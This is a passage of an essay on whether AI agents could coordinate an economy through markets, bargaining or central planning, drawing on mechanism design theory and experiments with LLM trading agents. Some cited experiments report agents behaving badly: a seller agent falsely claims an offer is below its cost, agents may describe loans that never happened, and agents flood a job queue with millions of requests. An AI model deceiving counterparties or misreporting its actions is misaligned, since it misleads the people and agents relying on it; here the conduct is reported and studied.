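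Some companies centralised such decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to forecast customer traffic and instruct each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. A shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think Walmart's sales data can now give headquarters the better knowledge.

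They admit that models do worse on rare cases and unusual tastes, and that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods. But they expect such cases to shrink as a share of the economy as AI improves.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also spread know-how outwards from headquarters. A restaurant chain's headquarters has tacit knowledge about marketing and supply, but an independent restaurant with good AI could forecast its own demand without joining a chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms supports sweeping conclusions about socialism. Mrs. Fields and Walmart bought their supplies at market prices, and rivals could take their customers if headquarters made bad decisions.

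### Where the records come from

Walmart's data also come from people's purchases, which a planner might bring to an end. A sales record shows, for example, that someone spent $4 on ice cream when they could have bought something else. A planning model trained on millions of such records may predict demand well, but if the planner replaces the shops, nobody will create new records. Cosmos Institute ends by arguing that a plan would destroy the system the planner needs to model.

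Old records would help for a while. If a tenth of the records that were still accurate went out of date each year, about 35% of the original set would be accurate after ten years. The planner would also have no records for anything invented in the meantime.

This rejoinder works best against a plan that abolishes the market for consumer goods. Lange kept that market, and Cottrell and Cockshott kept a version of it, so their planners would still see what people bought. They would lose the bids that independent firms make for machines and materials, which reflect each firm's guess about products that don't exist yet. They could run their own trials to replace some of that information, if the planning office was willing to fund ideas it expected to fail.

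### Do agents discover anything?

Some followers of Mises and Hayek have used the discovery argument against markets of AI agents. Mises Wire's *When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies* argues that when people fix both agents' objectives in advance, the agents can only work out a price that those objectives already implied. A shopper who pays $12 instead of walking to a competitor reveals something about herself that no algorithm could have extracted beforehand. On this view, an economy of agents is closer to central planning than to a market, because people set the agents' objectives just as planners set targets.

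The argument is mistaken because the agents' objectives can imply a price that nobody knows. A, B and C had fixed values for GPU-hours, but none of them could have worked out the clearing price of $6.50 from its own row of the table. The agents in the Yale negotiations knew only their own limits, whereas Mises Wire compares agent trading to a game of complete information, in which each player knows what the others want. Hayek's tin users didn't discover new wants either when they cut back, but he still thought their response showed why prices are useful.

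The comparison with planning fails for a similar reason. A planning office has the full list of its targets, but nobody has a full list of the objectives that a million principals set for their own agents.

Mises Wire cites digital advertising, where algorithms have long done both the buying and the selling, as evidence. It puts the share of spending lost to fraud at 20 to 30%, partly because the buying algorithms can't tell human attention from bots. This is a good reason to worry about agents that pursue a poor measure of what their principals want. But without a similar market run by people for comparison, it is hard to know how much of the fraud automation causes.

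Mises Wire's argument is stronger for new products. Suppose every shopper in 1979 had told an agent to find the best tape recorder. The agents would all have rejected the Walkman because it couldn't record. Sony would have sold none and concluded that its surveys were right.

### Letting agents explore

An agent can have a fixed objective and still try new things. Suppose an agent orders its principal's lunch 200 days a year, and the usual lunch is worth $2 more than it costs. Lunch from a new restaurant has a 20% chance of being worth $4 more than it costs and an 80% chance of being worth $1 less. On average the new lunch is worth its price, so an agent that judges each order separately will never try it.

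An agent that considers the whole year will try it once. The trial loses $2 on average compared with the usual lunch, but it has a 20% chance of leading to a gain of $2 on each of the remaining 199 days, which is worth about $80 on average. The agent still aims to get good lunches, but it needs the principal to say whether this one was good.

This kind of exploration only covers options that somebody already offers. The economist Israel Kirzner described a mother who pays five dollars for a toy to calm her teething child, then sees that it is just marbles in a clear container, which she could have made at home for under a dollar. She had all the facts but hadn't noticed the opportunity. Kirzner called the quality she lacked "alertness". A Mises Wire article claims that nobody can encode alertness in an AI's objective, but it doesn't test that prediction.

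### Asking the principal

Agents can also go back to their principals. Kiesling's *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions* (2026) treats a person and their agent as a single participant in the market. Its example is a household whose agent buys electricity overnight and decides when to charge the car. The family may learn what it cares about only when it sees the results and says, "That's not what I meant". Each correction gives the agent information that nobody could have given it at the start. If this continues, people will still discover what they want for themselves, and their agents will act on it.

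People who use coding agents already work out some of their objectives as they go. Anthropic found that in Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

But consulting people takes time. If a household's agent made 200 decisions a day and each question took 30 seconds to answer, the family would spend an hour and 40 minutes a day answering. Companies that use many agents already have this problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person.

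The answers may also reflect the agent's views more than the person's. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts each did a realistic statistical analysis with a coding agent. In 86% of cases, they chose the option the agent had been randomly assigned to favour, compared with the roughly 50% expected if there were two options and the agent had no influence. An agent that recommends a restaurant and then asks for approval may therefore learn very little about its principal. It would probably learn more by asking before recommending anything, or by watching what the person does later.

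### A five-minute chat about books

Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, measured how much an agent learns from a brief conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then pitched each person's book and haggled with other people's agents on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to take home a summer read they would enjoy.

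Each participant also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared this ranking with the agent's guess. The agent put 61% of the pairs of books in the right order. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but random guessing would get 50% on average.

The agents traded well given the information they had. The market fell short mostly because they didn't know enough about the participants. An agent that misunderstands what its principal likes will get the wrong book, however well it negotiates.

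An agent that misunderstands what its owner wants would spoil a market, a negotiation or a plan in the same way. Suppose Ana owns a thriller and Ben owns a history book. Ben's agent knows his tastes exactly, but Ana's agent thinks she prefers the book she likes less.

| | Thriller | History book |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to Ana | $4 | $9 |
| Ana's agent's estimate | $10 | $5 |
| Worth to Ben | $8 | $5 |

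The books are worth $9 + $8 = $17 to their owners if they swap, and $4 + $5 = $9 if they don't.

In a negotiation, Ana's agent would want the history book plus at least $5 for the thriller, and Ben's agent would add no more than $3, so they would make no deal. In a market, supply would match demand if the thriller cost $4 more than the history book. At those prices, Ana's agent would keep the thriller and Ben's would keep the history book. A planner who relied on the agents' figures would value leaving the books where they are at $15 and swapping them at $13. All three methods therefore leave the books where they are, which loses $8 of value even though nobody has lied.

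Even if such mistakes averaged out across a large market, Ana would still have the wrong book. The methods differ more in how they correct the mistake. With trade, Ana can swap the thriller after reading a chapter, without anyone's permission. Under a plan, she would need an office that took returns, and the planner would have to learn from them.

A longer chat would presumably help. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make it easier to find out what people want, but note that users weigh the quality of a decision against the effort it takes. Someone might spend an hour briefing an agent that is buying a house, but very few people would do that for a paperback.

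### What would settle it

The 61% figure can't settle the dispute, because it compares the agents' guesses with a ranking people gave with nothing at stake. Someone might rank a classic novel above a thriller and then take the thriller to the beach. People who think a choice counts only when something is at stake would count only the decision to take the thriller.

A better experiment would have models predict real purchases. One model would be given conversations and other records of people's lives, but nothing about what they had bought. Another would also be given their past purchases. The researchers would need to check how often people make the same choice twice, since even a perfect model of someone's tastes can't predict a whim. If the model without purchase records did just as well, planners could learn preferences without observing real choices, and the loss of market data would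 no longer be much of an objection to planning.

Researchers could also stop giving a model new sales data and measure how quickly its forecasts got worse. A slow decline would mean planners could manage with occasional trials instead of a permanent market.

New products would be the hardest test. A model would have to forecast their sales before launch, including sales of products that the company's own staff wanted to cancel, and some of those products would have to go on sale anyway so that researchers could check the forecasts. If models forecast sales of bread well and sales of the next Walkman badly, a planner could safely stock the shops but should not be able to stop others from launching new products.

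## Will agents tell the truth?

Ana's agent made an honest mistake about which book she would prefer. But an agent can also know exactly what its principal wants and report something else, because its report affects what the principal gets. Private information is what an agent knows about its own values or costs that others don't. It causes problems under all three mechanisms because an agent can hide its demand from a market, bluff when it bargains or exaggerate its need to a planner.

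Economists study prices, bargaining and central planning with one theory, called mechanism design. The Nobel Prize Committee's *Leonid Hurwicz, Eric S. Maskin and Roger B. Myerson* (2007) notes that even within firms, market prices guide some transactions, people negotiate others, and managers dictate the rest. Economists use the theory, which builds on Hurwicz's framework, to work out which messages agents will send if each cares only about its own gain.

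### Erika's piano

The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) uses a seller, Erika, and a buyer, Peter, to explain the problem. Erika has a piano that is worth $40 to her. She and Peter hold a double auction, a market in which buyers submit bids, sellers submit asks, and a fixed rule matches them. Here, if Peter's bid is at least as high as Erika's ask, he buys the piano at the midpoint between the two.

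If both named their true values, they would trade whenever Peter valued the piano more than Erika did. But Erika does better by asking for slightly more than $40. She loses a sale only if Peter's bid falls between $40 and her asking price, and that sale would have earned her almost nothing. If he bids much more, she still sells and gets a higher price. Peter has the same reason to bid low, so the piano may stay with Erika even when he values it more than she does.

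A planner who asked both agents for their values and applied the same rule would get the same false answers, because the two procedures are formally identical.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of rules fully solves the problem. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know their own value for an item and treat the other's as a random draw from some range. The draws are independent, the ranges overlap, and any value within a range is possible. If both sides take part voluntarily and act in their own interest, and no outsider adds money, no rules can ensure that the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

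The theorem covers every possible way of haggling because of an argument called the revelation principle. For any bargaining game, a broker could ask both sides for their values in confidence, play each side's best strategy for it and announce the result. Neither side would gain by lying, because the broker would then play the best strategy for the wrong value. So if no broker who gets truthful answers can arrange every worthwhile sale, no other procedure can either.

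This limits how much AI agents can help by lowering the cost of negotiation. Even if haggling were free and instant, each side would still have a reason to hide the worst terms it would accept. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) describes private information as a serious hindrance to mutually beneficial agreements, discussing cases from labour contracts to patent portfolios.

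### A quarter of the range

The size of the loss depends on what each side believes about the other. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and they use the same double auction as Erika and Peter. In the best-known equilibrium, the seller asks for $25 plus two-thirds of its cost, and the buyer bids $8.33 plus two-thirds of its value. Neither can do better given what the other does. Economists call this the linear equilibrium because each side's strategy forms a straight line on a graph wherever a sale is possible.

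A seller whose cost is $60 therefore asks for $65. A buyer who values the item at $100 bids $75, and they trade at $70. A buyer who values it at $80 bids only $61.67, so they don't trade and miss out on a combined gain of $20. In general, a buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25, a quarter of the range.

| | Chance of a sale | Average gain per sale | Average gain per meeting |
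|---|---|---|---|
| If every worthwhile sale happened | 50% | $33.33 | $16.67 |
| In the linear equilibrium | 28.1% | $50 | $14.06 |

The equilibrium captures 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible gains. It loses nearly half of the worthwhile sales, but only those that would have created the least value.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no equilibrium of any voluntary, unsubsidised bargaining game does better in this case. In any such game, the average gain per sale must be at least $50. If every worthwhile sale went ahead, the average would be only $33.33, so some sales with smaller gains must fail. Garratt and Pycia explain that each side must receive enough of the gains to make honesty worthwhile, and the gains are too small to give both sides enough. An outsider could make up the difference, but the subsidy would have to average $16.67 per meeting, as much as the buyer and seller together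 would gain from the sales.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a language model hiding its true cost. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent was selling an item that cost it $22.40 to a GPT-5.1 agent that valued it at $26.60. When the buyer offered $25, the seller replied that this was below its cost and asked for $34, though it had noted in its private reasoning that $25 would bring a profit of $2.60. The buyer concluded that the cost was probably above $25 and stopped at $26, which the seller also refused. Values and costs in this experiment ranged from $20 to $100, so a deal with a combined gain of only $4.20 would have failed in the linear equilibrium too.

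### Ways around the theorem

The theorem has exceptions. For example, if the seller's cost is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's value is either $0 or $3, every worthwhile sale happens at a fixed price of $2. Garratt and Pycia find that the result depends on the assumption that an item's value in money does not change with how much money its owner has. This assumption is reasonable for a bicycle but less so for a house.

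The most important exception for AI is that agents may not play their best strategies. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, analyses the same double auction with traders who think only a step or two ahead, as people in experiments often do. Some traders expect the other side to name a random price. They bargain too hard, and only 12.5% of their meetings end in a sale. Others expect to meet one of these hard bargainers, so they make more generous offers. When two of these more generous traders meet, they trade about 35% of the time and capture about 93% of the possible gains, which is more than any equilibrium allows.

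The agents in the Yale negotiations completed about 94% of the worthwhile deals, compared with 56% in the linear equilibrium. The comparison is rough, because the Yale agents could look up past prices and their limits did not follow the distribution assumed in the theory. Still, it suggests that language models may lose less value to bluffing than the theory predicts for perfectly strategic traders.

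Developers could go further and try to train agents never to mislead. But if the seller with a cost of $60 asked for exactly $60, the buyer who bids $75 would pay $67.50 instead of $70. The seller's principal would lose $2.50 by using the honest agent, and might switch to another agent or tell the honest one that the item cost $70.

### Adding traders

Competition reduces the problem because each trader has less influence on the price. In *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989) calculated how quickly the problem shrinks when values and costs are spread evenly over the same range. They compared the best possible trading rules with a price fixed in the middle of that range.

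| Buyers, with an equal number of sellers | Gains lost under the best rules | Gains lost at a fixed price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 21.9% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 16.1% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 12.6% |

Agents can't change a fixed price, so they gain nothing by lying about whether they want to trade at it. But if more agents want to buy than sell, the rule picks buyers at random, and one who values the item at $51 may get it ahead of one who values it at $95. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that with one buyer and one seller, a fixed price can lose half of the possible gains from trade, even when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

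The best rules would be hard to use because they change whenever the likely range of traders' values changes. Gresik and Satterthwaite expected ordinary double auctions to improve at a similar rate, and Satterthwaite and a colleague confirmed this for one type. The calculations also assume that traders' values are independent, which may not be true of agents that rely on the same model to estimate what something is worth.

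So private information is a weak objection to a market with dozens of buyers and sellers of GPU-hours, unless they coordinate their lies. It is a much stronger objection to bargaining over something like a broken folding bicycle, where bargaining otherwise has an advantage over posted prices.

### Lying to the planner

The planner with five GPU-hours relied on an accurate table of values. Suppose B claims that its first two hours are worth $12 and $11, when they are really worth $8 and $6. The planner gives B two hours and A three. B now has hours worth $14 to its principal instead of $8, but A has lost an hour worth $7. The total true value falls from $42 to $41.

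If there is no penalty for exaggerating, A and C will do it too, and the planner will learn nothing from the reports. One remedy is to charge each agent for the loss it causes the others. These charges are called Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, after the three economists who developed the idea between 1961 and 1973.

Without B, A would have used all five hours, which are worth $40 to it. If B reports honestly and takes one hour, A is left with four, worth $34, so B pays the $6 difference. If B lies and takes two, A is left with three, worth $27, and B pays $13.

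| B's report | Hours B gets | Worth to B | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | $8 | $6 | $2 |
| Exaggerated | 2 | $14 | $13 | $1 |

Lying gets B a second hour for $7, which is $1 more than the hour is worth to it. In both cases, B's net gain is the true total minus $40. B can't affect the $40, so it can gain only by raising the total, which is also what the planner wants. Honesty remains B's best policy whatever the others report. According to Rothkopf, the key feature is that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not the price it pays.

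The payments also remove A's incentive to hide its demand. At a single market price, A gained $2.50 by pretending not to want a fourth hour. Under these payments, A pays $19 for four hours and has a net gain of $15. If it asked for only three, it would pay $13 and have a net gain of $14.

### The cost of honest reports

The payments total $25 in this example, $19 from A and $6 from B. A cloud company selling its own computing time could keep the money. But if the planner shared it equally among the three agents, B could gain by claiming that its second hour was worth $6.90. The allocation would stay the same, but A's payment would rise by 90 cents and B's share of the money by 30 cents. To keep agents honest, the planner must not let an agent's report affect that agent's share.

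If C owned the hours, the planner would have the opposite problem, a $17 shortfall. By the same principle, C should receive the full $42 that its hours create for A and B, but they would pay only $25. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit William Vickrey with proving the general result that no mechanism can always make honesty the best policy, always reach an efficient outcome and never need a subsidy.

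Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a way to balance the budget by accepting a weaker guarantee that honesty is an agent's best policy on average if the others are honest. Some agents may then expect to lose by taking part, and they would leave a voluntary market. A planner with the power to make them stay could get efficient results without a subsidy, which gives planning an advantage over voluntary trade. A company has that power over its own agents, but it would need a law or a contract to make anyone else's agents stay.

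The payments also require a lot of reporting and computing. At a market price, an agent only has to say how many hours it wants. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, it must report a value for every quantity it might receive, or for every bundle if the goods differ. The planner must then solve the allocation problem once with everyone and again without each agent, up to 1,001 times for a thousand agents. Approximate solutions can undermine the guarantee, because an agent may be able to get a better plan by misreporting. This is a significant drawback because good approximations were one of the planner's best answers to the computing objection.

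Agents may also fail to recognize that telling the truth is their best strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two small Llama models in a single-item auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The winning bidder valued the item at 90, and its closest rival valued it at 65. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

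The right bidder won every time, since any bid above 65 was enough. But against a rival at 85, a bid of 75 would have lost an auction the agent should have won. Both models are old and weak by current standards, so the result is only weak evidence about the best agents. Still, it shows that a planner can't confirm that reports are honest just by checking that the outcome was good.

### Publishing everyone's values

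Publishing private information may not be enough to prevent these failures, because traders can still hold out for better prices. In an example from Gresik and Satterthwaite, a seller values an item at $48 and a buyer values it at $52. If everyone knows both values, a mediator can propose $50, and both will accept. Without a mediator, the seller may hold out for $51.90 and the buyer for $48.10.

Erdogan and colleagues tested what language models do with such information. They gave ten models three tasks: exchanging several resources, bargaining over one item, and trading in a double auction. They told each agent to maximise its own gain. Some agents knew only their own values, some also knew how the other participants' values ranked, and some knew everyone's exact values.

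In each auction, three buyers and three sellers named their prices simultaneously in a single round. The rule paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and stopped at the first pair whose bid was below the ask. The table shows the share of possible gains that copies of the same model achieved.

| Model | Knowing only the rankings | Knowing exact values |
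|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Exact values reduced the gains for nine of the ten models. The auctions still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but the buyers' bids fell below the sellers' asking prices. Suppose a buyer values an item at $80 and it costs the seller $40. If each knows the other's figure, the seller might ask for $70 and the buyer might bid $50, and they lose a trade worth $40. The losses were greatest where every worthwhile trade had a wide margin like this, because each side could see how much it might gain. Auctions that mixed two different models also did worse with exact values.

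The size of these losses may not carry over to real markets. The models ran at a low reasoning setting, and a trader who asks for too much might recover by revising the offer. Knowing exact values did help some agents in the bargaining task. With up to six messages, Grok 4.7's agents reached a deal every time, compared with 80% when they knew only that a deal was possible. But they split the gains very unevenly, with sellers taking 98.7% when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did.

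When agents exchanged resources, the effect of giving exact values instead of rankings depended on the number of resources. With two, rankings were usually enough to find a good exchange, and exact values mostly showed an agent how much more it could demand. GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains fell from 97.7% with rankings to 90.8% with exact values, though Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten resources, good exchanges were harder to find, and exact values helped nine of the ten models. GPT-5.1's share rose from 63.8% to 80.4%, while GPT-6 Sol's barely changed.

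A market designer therefore has to weigh the benefits of publishing agents' values against the risks. Publishing them helps agents find good trades, which matters most when there are many possible trades. But agents can also use the information to press for a larger share of the gains, which can prevent trades that were already easy to find.

### A mediator with the right numbers

Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the information to a mediator, using four models and 30 of the two-resource markets. The mediator was a third copy of the same model and was told to maximise the total gains. It proposed one exchange, which each agent privately accepted or rejected.

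The mediator came close to the best possible results, and did better than direct negotiation, when it knew everyone's exact values. Direct negotiation produced larger gains when the mediator knew only the rankings or nothing about the agents' values, because the agents could learn about each other as they talked. Agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better when they knew only the rankings than when they knew exact values.

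The experiment supports part of the case for planning. Given accurate values, a language model can find a good allocation, and self-interested agents will usually accept it even though they can refuse. But finding that allocation was easy with only two agents and two resources. The mediator also had a different goal from the negotiators and followed a different procedure, so the difference in who held the information may not fully explain the improvement.

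The experiment leaves out the planner's hardest problem, getting accurate values. The experimenters supplied the true values, so the agents had no chance to lie to the mediator. If the agents had reported their own values, each could have claimed to value the goods it was giving up more than it did, in the hope of getting more in return. A fairer test of planning would let the agents report their own values, with and without Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, and compare the results with direct negotiation.

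A planner doesn't need such payments if it can check reports another way. A company could compare B's claim of $12 with what B's earlier GPU-hours produced. But it would rarely have such records for another firm's agent, and even if it could prove that the agent had followed its instructions, those instructions might not contain that firm's true values.

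## What happens when language models try each mechanism

In the Erdogan experiment, a mediator that knew everyone's values got better results than agents negotiating directly. Few experiments compare mechanisms like this. Most, like Project Deal, put agents under one set of rules and measure how well they trade. The few comparisons use small invented economies, and their results depend a lot on how the experimenters built the planner or the market.

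### Barter, a planner, IOUs and an exchange

In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Krishnan and Imas tried four mechanisms on the same problem. Each agent started with one good and wanted a different one. There were as many goods as agents, and each agent could take one action per round. An agent succeeded if it got the good it wanted.

Barter worked for very small groups, but with eight to twelve agents the success rate fell below 50%. Barter gets difficult when no two agents want each other's goods. Suppose the agent with apples wants bread, the one with bread wants cheese, the one with cheese wants dates, and the one with dates wants apples. All four can still get what they want if the apples are traded three times, first for bread, then for cheese and then for dates. But the agents with bread and cheese must then use the apples as money, accepting them only because they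 expect someone else to take them.

Larger groups depend more on such chains. If exactly one agent wants each good and who wants what is otherwise random, swaps that give both sides what they want will satisfy only about one agent on average, whether the group has eight members or twelve.

Krishnan and Imas then added a central planner with what they call "omniscience". It improved results only slightly, and they conclude that planning is inefficient and infeasible. They don't explain how the planner worked, but the problem is easy for a planner that knows what everyone has and wants. It only has to tell each agent to hand its good to whoever wants it, and a few lines of ordinary code could write those orders. The exchange they tested later satisfied every agent, so if the wants were the same, a complete solution existed and the planner must have failed for some other reason. Perhaps a language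 model lost track of who had and wanted what, or the agents didn't follow its instructions. Either would be a real problem for a company using an orchestrator, but Hayek's argument was about planners that lack the information they need.

The third mechanism let agents give one another IOUs. A few trades followed, but the IOUs never circulated as money, even though the models could explain in conversation why money would help. When a reader asked what had gone wrong, Krishnan replied that the agents "never made the leap" unless someone told them they had money and should use it.

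One possible reason is that no agent gains by being the first to accept a stranger's IOU, which is useful only if others will accept it too. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) found a similar lack of initiative in simulated worlds where nobody told the agents to act like a market. When those worlds had no production, the agents talked and managed public services but transferred almost nothing to one another. The paper warns that agents may also describe loans that never change anyone's balance, so researchers should check the agents' accounts as well as what they say.

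Finally, Krishnan and Imas built an exchange where agents could post bids and offers in a common currency. Every agent got what it wanted, and the number of messages grew only in proportion to the number of agents. With eight agents, the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23.

Prices stayed fixed in that run, so it didn't test whether free prices work. Nothing would have pushed them up or down if each good had one seller and one buyer. With every good priced at one token, each agent could sell its own good and spend the token on the good it wanted. Hayek's argument was about what happens when tin becomes scarce. To test that, the experimenters could remove one good halfway through, or have two agents want the same good but value it differently.

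The result is better evidence for having a common currency and a central place to trade, both of which a planner could also provide. The agents didn't invent either one. Krishnan and Imas conclude that an economy of agents needs "top-down engineering", including payment systems, reputations and marketplaces.

One reader objected that agents less capable than people can't show how superhuman agents would organise themselves. The objection is fair for the conclusion about money, since a more capable model might see at once that apples could serve as currency. It matters less for the exchange, which already worked every time.

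### Finding a partner

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared negotiation with central rules in markets without prices. Five agents on one side, such as job seekers, had to pair up with five on the other, such as companies. All the agents knew each other's preferences. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran each combination of rule, model, story and preferences 100 times.

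Negotiation took two forms, each lasting up to 30 rounds. In one, the software paired agents at random every round. In the other, job seekers chose which company to approach. They could chat or formally apply, and the company could accept or reject an application.

Under the central rules, each job seeker instead submitted a ranking of the companies, and software worked out the matches. In Gale and Shapley's method, known as deferred acceptance, each job seeker applies to their first choice. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. If an applicant it prefers arrives later, the company drops the one it was keeping. The matches become final when the applications stop.

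That delay stops a company from committing to one applicant before it hears from another it prefers. If everyone ranks honestly, the matches are stable, meaning that no job seeker and company would both rather have each other than their matches, and nobody would rather be unmatched.

Deferred acceptance gave stable matches at least 86% of the time under every combination of conditions. Negotiation never did better than 60% when meetings were random. Letting job seekers choose whom to approach helped, but the results varied widely with the set of preferences. Negotiation then produced stable matches 99% or 100% of the time in three cases, but less than 70% of the time in most.

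Hoshino and colleagues also measured efficiency from the job seekers' side, counting a set of matches as efficient if no rearrangement could help one job seeker without hurting another. A lottery in which job seekers pick companies in random order did best, producing efficient matches at least 99% of the time, compared with at most 46% for random meetings. But both the measure and the lottery ignore companies' preferences, so matches that count as efficient may still suit employers poorly.

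The central rules also depended on honest rankings. Under deferred acceptance, no job seeker can gain by lying. For two sets of preferences taken from an earlier experiment with people, the models reported honestly 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people. In the lottery, the models were honest at least 99% of the time.

The models lied much more under an older method once used by Boston's schools, and lying often helped them. That method makes acceptances final at each step, so people can end up worse off for naming a popular first choice. The models thus behaved roughly as mechanism design theory predicts, which suggests that a planner would get more honest answers with a well-designed rule than with a careless one.

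One exception was top trading cycles, a method that gives job seekers no reason to lie but has a complicated procedure. Gemini's honesty under it was typically between 70% and 90%. GPT-5.2 was also less honest in a story about job seekers than in stories about students or parents choosing a nursery, even though the preferences were the same. A theory based only on preferences would not predict this difference. The models sometimes recognised the rules and recalled the best strategy from their training, so they might be less honest under an unfamiliar rule.

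The study supports central matching over unstructured talk, at least for ten agents with fixed preferences. Both models are old by current standards, and GPT-5.2 ran with its extended reasoning turned off, which may have hurt it more in a 30-round negotiation than in writing one list. The study also had no version with prices, such as one where companies could offer higher wages to attract the people they wanted.

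### Penny by penny

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) let prices move freely in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, which repeats a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. Smith showed that small groups of people trading in a double auction soon reach the clearing price, though none of them knows what it is.

There were 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The buyers' maximum prices ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25, and so did the sellers' minimum prices. The clearing price was $2. At that price, the five best trades create gains of $2.50, $2, $1.50, $1 and $0.50, for a total of $7.50. A sixth trade, between a buyer and a seller who both value the good at $2, would add no gain.

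In each round, the software picked agents at random and let them make an offer. A new bid had to beat the highest existing bid, and a new ask had to undercut the lowest existing ask. A trade happened as soon as a bid met an ask. There were five rounds of up to 300 turns each. The table compares the first round with the last, averaged over ten runs for each model. The price spread measures how far prices typically were from $2, as a percentage of $2.

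| Traders | Number of trades | Price spread | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in 1962 | 5 → 6 | 11.8% → 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | 27.6% → 11.7% | 79% → 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | 24.7% → 28.1% | 83% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | 20.1% → 15.6% | 47% → 67% |

No model matched the people. Prices set by GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three, moved steadily closer to the clearing price. Gemini's prices showed no lasting improvement. GPT-5.4 did worst in the fourth round, when its agents captured 36% of the possible gains, or $2.70 out of $7.50.

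The main reason was that the agents, each trying to get the best price for itself, improved their offers by one cent at a time. If the highest bid is $1 and the lowest ask is $3, closing the gap this way takes about 200 offers, which is two-thirds of a round for a single trade. Gemini's agents would typically close a gap of about 50 cents in one step to make a deal, whereas GPT-5.4's almost always waited until the gap had nearly disappeared, and by then the round was often over.

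GPT-5.4's agents could also be strangely generous. Once one side had made the first offer in an experiment, the other side nearly always opened with the worst price it would accept. A seller whose minimum was $1 might ask for $1, although it could have started higher and come down later.

Struski and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit on turns might have allowed more trades, but they argue that slow markets waste gains in the meantime. That is true if the delay matters, but it may not matter for software that can make 300 offers in a few minutes. People in Smith's experiments could at least see that the session would have to end, whereas these agents couldn't judge how long it was safe to wait, because their instructions mentioned a limit on orders without giving the number.

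Requiring each new offer to improve on the last by at least ten cents might help a lot, since the same $2 gap would then close in at most 20 steps. The Erdogan auctions avoided such delays by having everyone name a price only once.

*Artificial Institutions* (2026) tested the effect of rules more directly by keeping the agents and their payoffs the same and changing only how they exchanged goods. Changing the exchange rules affected the results about as much as switching between very different model families. Double auctions with continuous trading, like Smith's, ranked in the middle on average, but their results varied a lot from model to model. The poor results in the table are therefore evidence against one kind of market with certain models, and a better-designed market might work well with those same models.

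### A queue with no rules

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no price, planner or other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

A program that asks 30 times a second makes 108,000 requests an hour, so about 22 such programs could send that many in an hour. Sending an extra request took almost no effort and might get a program's job in first. But once every program did this, each had to send more requests just to keep up.

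Any of the three mechanisms could have helped. At a tenth of a cent per request, the flood would have cost $2,400, or about $20 for each accepted job, and few agents would have kept polling. A planner could have put the jobs in order and told the agents to wait. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and their willingness to cooperate. The experiment shows that the agents needed some rule, but Anthropic reports no comparison of these remedies, so it is unclear which rule they needed.

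Anthropic blames part of the problem on how alike the agents are. Some people would probably have polled the queue less often, or left and come back later. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their own branch of a software project the same name. Prices might not solve this, because a thousand copies of one model could all rush to the same cheap supplier.

### An agent as chief executive

Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. One version of the instructions told the agents to form teams. Another specified the teams, such as programmers, artists and testers. A third named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

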